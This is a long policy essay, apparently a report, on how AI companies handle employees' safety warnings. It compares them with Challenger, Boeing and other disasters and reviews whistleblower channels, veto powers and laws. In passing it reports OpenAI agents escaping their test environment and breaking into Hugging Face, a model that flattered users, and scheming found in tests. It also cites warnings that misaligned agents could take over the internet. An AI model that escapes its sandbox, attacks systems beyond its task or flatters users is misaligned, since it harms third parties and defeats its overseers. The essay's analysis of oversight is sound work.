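David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes his essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger as models improved. The method can work if people learn enough from small failures to prevent large ones.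 OpenAI had a small failure on 4 July and restarted its tests three days later.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the break-in. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Nothing public indicates that any of the three wrote the emails about monitoring.

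A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees in which they describe their work and defend their conduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports what each of them said about the reasons they were given for their dismissal.

| Researcher | Work | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
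|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the investigation | The way he communicated with METR | He tried to follow the policies as they stood, and talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | The investigation, and joint commitments by AI companies to keep models monitorable | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed |
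| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of a program on showing that models are safe | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, and she reported the accident within minutes |

OpenAI gives a different account, calling the matter a "breach of trust" and saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. But it has not said publicly what information they mishandled or who received it. METR declined to comment.

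The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say staff were still working out policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that OpenAI punished them for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. Publishing the policies, with their dates, would help settle this. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the evidence against the three, since it could expose private or sensitive information, but those reasons apply less strongly to the rules.

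The dismissals came about five weeks after METR and Redwood Research published their findings. That timing is suspicious, but it fits both accounts. A company that resented the investigation might want to get rid of the people who had helped with it. But those people also had more opportunities to break the rules on sharing sensitive information, because they had an unusual amount of it and unusually close contact with outsiders.

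In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used a term Wang had coined and called for slowing down the development of the most advanced AI. There is no public sign that the company punished them as a group, which counts against the idea that it fires people simply for speaking out. But signing a petition does not give an outside investigator any new information, so OpenAI could tolerate open criticism and still be quick to punish people who work closely with outsiders.

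The three researchers say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They are not neutral witnesses, and the effect is hard to measure because frightened employees tend not to admit that they are afraid. But as with Beiermeister's dismissal, the worry is reasonable whatever OpenAI's motives were. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong is safest telling outside evaluators as little as possible.

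That would make it harder for outsiders to learn what OpenAI's staff knew before the next accident. On 12 September Altman had promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out. OpenAI said it was still committed to the plan and agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

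## How far the historical cases apply to AI developers

OpenAI's handling of its agents resembles the older cases, but the resemblance does not show that the causes are the same. Two papers from 2026 compare AI companies with the organizations behind earlier disasters. They discuss many of the same accidents but differ on what people should fear from AI.

### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, and that AI companies now show all four.

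| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped | Companies race each other, and the US races China |
| False assurance from earlier success | Shuttles survived damage to their O-rings | A model that causes no disaster makes the next one seem safer |
| Structural secrecy | Facts about the reactor did not reach people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who approve launches |
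| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees checked designs for the FAA | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Without an established safety standard, companies tend to treat whatever the industry already does as the standard. A company can then become less safe without being reckless, even if it completes every check.

The evidence from OpenAI supports three of the four mechanisms. Executives cited the schedule when employees asked for better monitoring, a team's observations of the agents never reached the leaders who handled incidents, and the company's own managers decided what to release. There is less direct evidence that earlier successes made OpenAI's staff overconfident.

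Production pressure, earlier successes and structural secrecy all contributed to the Challenger launch. Barkett and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they write that such mechanisms appeared separately in the older cases but appear together in AI.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that they have no "smoking gun". Researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could happen at a company that is learning under difficult conditions. AI companies employ large safety teams and know more about the risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

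### Whole systems in use

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is much less exceptional. It defines an AI system as the model together with the people, incentives and procedures around it, and attributes accidents to how these interact. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the software had also failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian.

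Another example is a program that chose patients for extra medical care, using past spending on their care as a measure of how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients in the US for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. BP's managers made a similar mistake when they judged the risk of explosions by the injury rate.

Kroll and colleagues point out that software companies already know how to put reliability ahead of a launch. Many use an "error budget", a limit on failures that leaders accept in advance. A service that must work 99.9 percent of the time can fail for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays new features. This works partly because failures cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues think outside pressure is necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

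Both papers treat good test scores as weak evidence of safety and call for giving people who object real influence over decisions. But Barkett and colleagues worry about an AI failure so large that nobody could recover or learn from it. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI "as a disaster in itself" and think that speculation about future systems distracts people from the ways real ones cause harm.

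This affects which warnings a company would look for. Kroll and colleagues would listen closely to a nurse who notices a medical chatbot recommending dangerous drug combinations. Barkett and colleagues give more weight to a researcher who finds a model scheming in a test, before anyone has used it.

The Hugging Face break-in fits Kroll and colleagues' advice better than their skepticism. As they would expect, OpenAI's alert rules and on-call staff mattered as much as the model. But the agents were in an internal test, and they attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. Someone who looked only at harm from AI products in use would have had little reason to worry about that test.

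### Dangers without a precedent

Boisjoly could point to a burned O-ring as evidence of a fault because the design did not allow hot gas to touch it. Some AI warnings also involve a clear standard. For example, OpenAI's agents had to stay inside their test environment, and its age checks had to recognize minors. An employee who reports that such a safeguard is failing is in much the same position as Boisjoly, so the older cases apply well to these warnings.

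The historical cases apply less well to warnings about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave such a warning when he announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

Two senior colleagues who remained at Anthropic publicly supported him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on how to make AI systems act as people intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

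Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it is not evidence that he is right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of the race but did not call it fake. Nothing public suggests that he had reported a particular fault that managers refused to fix, so his statement is closer to Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities than to Boisjoly's memo.

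Hubinger's estimate is also hard to check. Feynman could compare NASA's figures with the record of earlier rockets, but no such record exists for superintelligence. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. The survey suggests the concern is common among experts, but it collected guesses rather than measuring a failure rate.

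A lack of precedent is a poor reason to dismiss a warning. TEPCO's analysts used a model of an earthquake that had struck farther north to warn that a similar one could strike off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one like it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the Hugging Face break-in as a near miss and as evidence of danger. NASA failed to treat the foam strike of October 2002 that way. Amodei argues that equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urges every AI company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

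### When safety staff disagree

Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic and its staff "do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei sounded more optimistic in November, writing that "with the right choices" people can make the risks "very small" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both could be right, because the right choices may exist even if nobody yet knows what they are. But Hubinger's statement gives a manager a much stronger reason to delay.

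When experts disagree, a warning is easier to set aside, because a manager who wants to go ahead can usually find an expert who agrees. Experts disagreed in the older cases too. Boeing's engineers gave each other conflicting answers about MCAS, but a realistic simulator test could have settled much of the argument. Nobody can run a similar test on a superintelligent system until someone builds one. Researchers can test today's models, but they may disagree about how far the results apply to much more capable ones.

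### New models every few months

A safe record is weaker evidence for AI than it was for the shuttle. In the earlier example of objectors and managers disagreeing about a spacecraft, it took about 114 safe flights to show that the objectors were probably wrong. If each AI model counts as one flight, a company that releases a new model every three months would need more than 28 years to build up the same record. Even then, the record would mean little unless the later models were about as risky as the earlier ones.

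They probably won't be. Nolan reports that on 28 August, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model.

Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company told regulators that the system's success on the KC-46 tanker was enough evidence that it was safe on the 737 MAX. But the tanker had a safer version of MCAS.

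Some of an AI company's safety record carries over from one model to the next, because much of the staff and many of the procedures stay the same. If on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, they might do the same with the next model. A company's response to small failures is therefore better evidence about its future safety than the number of models it has released without a disaster.

### Leaders who give the warning

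Feynman found that NASA's managers were far more confident than its engineers. Marks describes the opposite at AI companies, where "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Calcalist, Coxon wrote that executives sound calmer in public than in private. These are two insiders' impressions, but public statements also suggest that the leaders are worried.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone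 to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expressed support (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

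There was little sign of a slowdown that autumn. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A comparison with the previous year cannot show whether work slowed after Amodei's essay, and he had written that progress would still seem fast. But outsiders cannot treat his call to slow down as evidence that Anthropic did so.

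Critics also doubt the leaders' motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's speed could protect Anthropic's lead, although the company could lose that lead if it slowed down alone.

### An ignored warning or a problem of competition

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped.

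This differs from the older cases because stopping would usually have removed most of the danger. NASA could have avoided the risk from cold O-rings by waiting for warmer weather. If one AI company stops, its rivals may build the same dangerous system. The rule for stopping then has to compare two probabilities. With *p* for the chance of disaster if the company continues, *q* for the chance if it stops alone, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost of stopping, it should stop if

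(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10 percent if all the companies race and 9.9 percent if one stops. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation. Delay might lead to some deaths, since Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases, but the remaining companies could still provide most of that benefit.

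To justify continuing, a leader who accepts a risk this large must therefore believe that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, or that it would increase the danger by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Coxon says Anthropic's staff believe that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. They may be right, but people at every company can believe this about themselves, and not all of them can be right.

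Acting together can also expose AI developers to legal challenges. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

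Altman's point helps distinguish ignored warnings from problems of competition. Boeing was competing fiercely with Airbus, but a second sensor would have protected Boeing's passengers whatever Airbus did. OpenAI could likewise have monitored its tests better whatever its rivals did. Executives who cite the race as a reason not to fix a danger inside their own company are giving in to ordinary production pressure and ignoring the warning.

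The warning about the whole industry's speed is different because leaders heard it, weighed it and repeated it in public, so it stalled only at the last step, acting on it. The obstacle is mainly competition, as long as each company does what it can alone. For example, Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has said it will do the same.

### Which features carry over

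Of the seven features compared across the older disasters, some apply to AI companies more clearly than others.

| Feature | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed burden of proof | Yes | Testers with doubts about the GPT-4o update had to make the case for delaying it |
| No independent power to stop | Yes | A company's own leaders usually decide whether to delay a launch |
| Boundary | Yes, at OpenAI | Leaders did not know what one team had seen the agents do |
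| Missing numbers | Yes, more strongly | Nobody can measure the failure rate of a system that does not exist |
| Fixed date | Partly | Launch dates create pressure, but companies choose them and can move them |
| Low rank | Not for warnings about the whole industry | Chief executives give these warnings themselves |
| Earlier successes | Untested | No one has shown that safe launches make AI staff less likely to act on a warning |

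It is also unclear whether junior staff at AI companies hold back more specific warnings because of their low rank, since outsiders rarely learn about concerns that staff never raise.

Whether AI companies are normalizing deviance is also untested, but Barkett and colleagues suggest a test. Researchers could collect every revision of the companies' safety frameworks, the published rules for which risks a company tests and what it must do about the results. They could record whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser, and what had happened just before it. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and loosen the rules in response to competition if they are drifting.

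OpenAI's new rule about pausing after an alert would count as learning, because it followed an accident and made the company stricter. But one rule is too little evidence to judge by, and the test would be hard to interpret because AI companies release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch.

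## Channels, veto powers and laws for dissent at AI developers

AI companies now have formal channels for safety concerns, and several governments protect some of the people who use them. Few measures give anyone outside management the power to stop work. In at least six of the ten main disasters from the DC-10 to the Titan, a warning reached someone with the authority to act, so a better channel alone would not have been enough.

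### What OpenAI does with a safety concern

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), employees, interns, contractors and others who work for the company can report an "AI safety concern". They need only believe in good faith that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, and do not have to show that anyone broke a rule. A concern normally goes through these steps:

1. The employee raises it in ordinary discussions with colleagues.
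2. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, the employee takes it to the Compliance department, or uses an anonymous hotline that Compliance runs.
3. Compliance consults people who know the subject.
4. Compliance either concludes that the right people are handling the decision, or passes the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board.
5. Compliance tells the employee when the review has ended.

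Compliance checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, not whether their decision is correct. Such a check could have helped with Dunn's memos at Babcock & Wilcox, because a reviewer would have found that nobody had decided how to respond to them. It might have done little for the Challenger engineers. Thiokol's vice presidents heard their objections and made a decision, so a reviewer could have closed the case.

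OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more rigorously than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, assigns an investigator to interview people, and normally gives an update within 30 days. Safety concerns get no such deadlines, and OpenAI does not consider its review of them a formal investigation. It says the review is meant to improve safety decisions by giving staff another way to be heard. But establishing the facts would also improve those decisions, and an investigator can do that without accusing anyone.

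OpenAI also doesn't promise to give the employee reasons, so its process falls short of formal dissent.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, welcomed OpenAI's separate category for safety concerns and the larger role for Compliance, which reduces the company lawyers' involvement. But the group found it unclear whether the experts Compliance consults would come from inside or outside OpenAI.

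### Channels at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels: an emergency alert system, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous line for suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Reports of breaches go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of that framework. When Anthropic first published its rules for the anonymous line, AIWI noted that they seemed to cover outside research partners as well as staff, but only for reports of framework breaches.

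A danger that nobody foresaw when writing the framework may not count as a breach of it. For example, no rule at OpenAI covered a model that flattered users in April 2025, so testers with doubts could not have reported a violation. Staff could raise such a concern in Anthropic's general forum, but it is less clear who would have to answer it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), last revised in May 2026, has a public log of changes. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This suits people like the Boeing engineers who asked about MCAS, who had a question but were not ready to make an accusation, though it would help only if somebody tested the answer.

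Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, review the company's plans when a model reaches a danger threshold. The framework does not give employees who disagree a right to a reply.

### Who can hold back a model

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety across the company.

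When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. One requires directors making safety decisions to consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure AI benefits everyone. In principle, this lets them delay a model without weighing the lost revenue. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this concession the most important.

That is more independent power to call a halt than existed in almost any of the ten disasters. But a power to delay releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. Directors also cannot act on a danger nobody has told them about, and in July 2026 even the leaders who handled incidents did not know about the agents' messages.

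Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision on a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the current version also requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the company's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026, it has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

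The extra approval is sensible because companies are tempted to argue that they add little to the risk their rivals already pose. Every company can truthfully claim this while the total risk keeps growing.

### How the written commitments score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

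Oversight was especially weak. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development. They also did not make clear who could veto a decision, so an employee who wanted to stop a launch would not know whom to persuade.

Companies could fix much of this by adopting each other's practices. The median score on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20 percent, but a company that adopted the best practice already in use on each criterion would score 75 percent. The gap was smaller for risk analysis, where much of the science does not yet exist.

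Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. This is a first piece of evidence on whether AI companies are normalizing deviance, though it does not show why they made the changes. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so they may not reflect how carefully a company listens to its staff.

### How the nuclear regulator answers an objection

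Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels that only report disagreement from those that try to resolve it. A reporting channel tells leaders that someone disagrees, while a resolution channel obliges them to examine the disagreement. OpenAI's falls somewhere in between. One of the best-established resolution channels belongs to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff can file what it calls a differing professional opinion. The process works as follows:

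1. The employee first tries to settle the disagreement informally.
2. If that fails, the employee writes down the agency's position, the reasons for disagreeing and the possible consequences of being wrong. A surrogate can present the case if the employee wants to remain anonymous.
3. A senior manager appoints a panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee proposes candidates for one of the seats.
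4. The panel talks to the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report.
5. The manager makes a decision and explains it to the employee in writing.
6. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff.

Many of the best-known warnings failed when decision-makers weighed them. NASA's dissent process sends an objection to the next manager up, who may be working to the same schedule. The nuclear regulator addresses this problem by adding a technical judgment from a panel of people who did not make the original decision. At Boeing, such a panel could have asked for a realistic test of how pilots would respond to a faulty sensor, instead of accepting a colleague's assurance.

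The panel can also disagree with the objector. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that newly discovered earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its license. He wanted it shut until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. A panel rejected his reasoning, and the agency dismissed his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Whether or not Peck was right, the agency considered and rejected his warning by the standard used for the older cases.

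Staff may still be afraid to use such a process. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often discouraged people from using government dissent channels, and that retaliation sometimes happens even though most agencies forbid it. A surrogate helps, but in a small team everyone may guess who objected.

AI companies would also need a much faster version. Peck waited until the following year for a final answer, and an AI company might release several models in that time. A panel with a week to report could still settle a narrow factual question, such as whether a monitor covers a particular kind of test. In longer disputes, managers would have to decide whether work should stop in the meantime.

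### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It grew partly out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which treated whistleblower protection as one way for the public to learn what AI companies know.

The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. To be protected, they must reasonably believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.

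Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter.

Monthly updates would have been useful at Babcock & Wilcox. Between his first memo and the accident at Three Mile Island, Dunn would have received about 13 of them, and directors would have heard about the problem roughly four times. After that many updates without a decision, someone would probably have asked why. At OpenAI, only about six weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' messages and the break-in, which left time for one monthly update. A quarterly report could easily have come too late.

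The act also shifts the burden of proof in retaliation disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This matters when outsiders have only two conflicting accounts of a dismissal. The rule covers only the treatment of the employee and does not require the company to prove that its model is safe.

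Critics think California's law protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final act covers employees but excludes contractors, and Boisjoly and Applegate both worked for contractors. It may also exclude an engineer who notices agents misusing an internal system but whose job does not include safety.

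The harm threshold excludes some recent AI cases. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, far fewer than 50. The break-in did much less than $1 billion in damage, but a warning about OpenAI's agents might still have qualified because the act covers potential harm. The employee would have needed good reason to expect harm that met the threshold.

The threshold does not apply to reports that a company has broken the act, for example by failing to follow its own published framework. The more precisely a company describes its safeguards, the easier it is for an employee to show that one is missing. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague.

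From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports. If it includes how many reports proved correct, managers will finally have a base rate for serious warnings about AI.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have created frameworks similar to SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put that law into practice. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's general whistleblower law was already broader than most because it protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law.

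The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. Companies must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can protect people who go to the press, but mainly if nobody acted on an earlier report or the danger is imminent.

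The EU's code of practice, which AI developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers more than reporting channels. One of its signs of a healthy safety culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Unlike a hotline, such a survey could reveal the kind of silence that the MBA students described.

These rules reach only part of the industry, because most of the staff who train frontier models work outside the EU.

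### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes it as the strongest proposal so far. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger falls below California's minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

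In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Their version also covers contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains protections. Congress had not adopted any of them when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

Supporters of a federal whistleblower law use the Hugging Face break-in to show why it matters. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and told a government agency. Most existing laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but running a poorly monitored test may be legal.

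Protection from retaliation would not have been enough for Lochridge at OceanGate, because the federal agency he complained to did not follow up properly. A law that encourages people to report technical dangers works only if whoever receives the reports understands them and can act on them.

### Outside auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of each board examine the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

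The original accord had no dates. In early December the White House announced dates that apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
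| Publish a timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls must address models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the Hugging Face break-in well. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies will write the standards themselves.

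An auditor who reports to the board can deliver warnings that managers might otherwise block. This would be most useful where information was held up, as it was at OpenAI in June and July, but the auditor needs good access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies make too little use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. The White House dates do not determine which level a company must buy.

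The Texas City refinery explosion shows that an accurate outside report may not prevent a disaster. The refinery's head accepted the Telos consultants' findings, but the refinery exploded two months after they reported. An auditor of an AI developer could also report accurately and have little effect, unless a serious finding obliges the company to act by a set date.

Some proposals would go further. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI, including independent evaluation. The Decoder reports in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* that OpenAI has called for mandatory testing before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections.

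For now, an executive order asks companies to submit some models to federal agencies 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order does not let the government stop a release. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration controls releases in practice through what amounts to a secret licensing system. If so, the government has some power to stop releases, but a worried employee cannot tell what standard it applies or whom to contact.

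### Confidentiality and too many concerns

Companies have good reasons to limit who hears a warning. Details of a security flaw could help an attacker, and a description of a model's knowledge of biology could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI lets staff report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first, but treats unauthorized disclosure to other outsiders as misconduct.

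Outside evaluators such as METR fall somewhere between government authorities and ordinary outsiders, so it can be unclear what employees may tell them. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October disputed what the rules allowed them to share. A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the evaluators staff may contact and the details they must leave out. Employees can often give a useful warning while revealing few secrets, for example by reporting that agents are escaping from a test without describing the flaw they used.

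A broad channel may also attract many weak concerns. OpenAI's examples of a reportable concern include a breach of its safety framework and a model that produces misleading outputs, which every model sometimes does. But reviewing these reports should take only a modest amount of staff time. If a company has 5,000 staff, one in ten reports a concern each year, and each report takes two days to review, the reviews would take 1,000 days of work a year, or four to five full-time people.

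Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless concerns may start to dismiss serious ones too. California's high threshold reduces that risk but excludes dangers that would kill fewer than 50 people. A company can instead accept all concerns and rank them by how bad the result would be if the employee were right.

### Letting staff stop the work

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a much stronger power for a hypothetical government project to build advanced AI. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by telling a designated person. The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause to safety staff. More senior people would have to approve each extension, and the board would make the final decision.

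Toyota uses a similar idea in its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord if they suspect a safety or quality problem. Many construction and manufacturing companies also let workers refuse or stop dangerous work.

One objection is that people who bear none of the cost of delay will stop work too often. In the example of the leaking dam, lowering the water was worthwhile if the chance of collapse was above 1 in 500. Suppose a safety officer would bear the full blame for a collapse but only 1 percent of the cost of lowering the water. That officer would want to lower it if the chance was above 1 in 50,000, and so would do it even if the area manager's estimate of 1 in 10,000 were right.

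Managers can have the opposite bias. A manager who bears the whole cost of lowering the water but only 1 percent of the loss from a collapse would wait until the chance of collapse exceeded 1 in 5, and so would ignore the inspector's estimate of 1 in 100. Either of them would make bad decisions if given sole control.

Short pauses reduce the conflict because they cost little. In the earlier example, where a break-in would cost $20 million, a $100,000 pause was worthwhile at odds above 1 in 200. An hour's pause that costs $1,000 is worthwhile at odds above 1 in 20,000, provided an hour is long enough to find and remove the danger. It therefore makes sense to let a junior employee stop a test briefly on weak evidence, and to require stronger evidence and a more senior decision to keep it stopped.

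Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use this power to sabotage a project while claiming to care about safety. Requiring approval after an hour limits the damage, although a determined person could keep asking for new pauses. The alternative is to let staff request a pause and have a safety team decide quickly. This makes sabotage harder but takes longer, and it works only if the safety team can approve a pause without consulting the people whose work it would delay.
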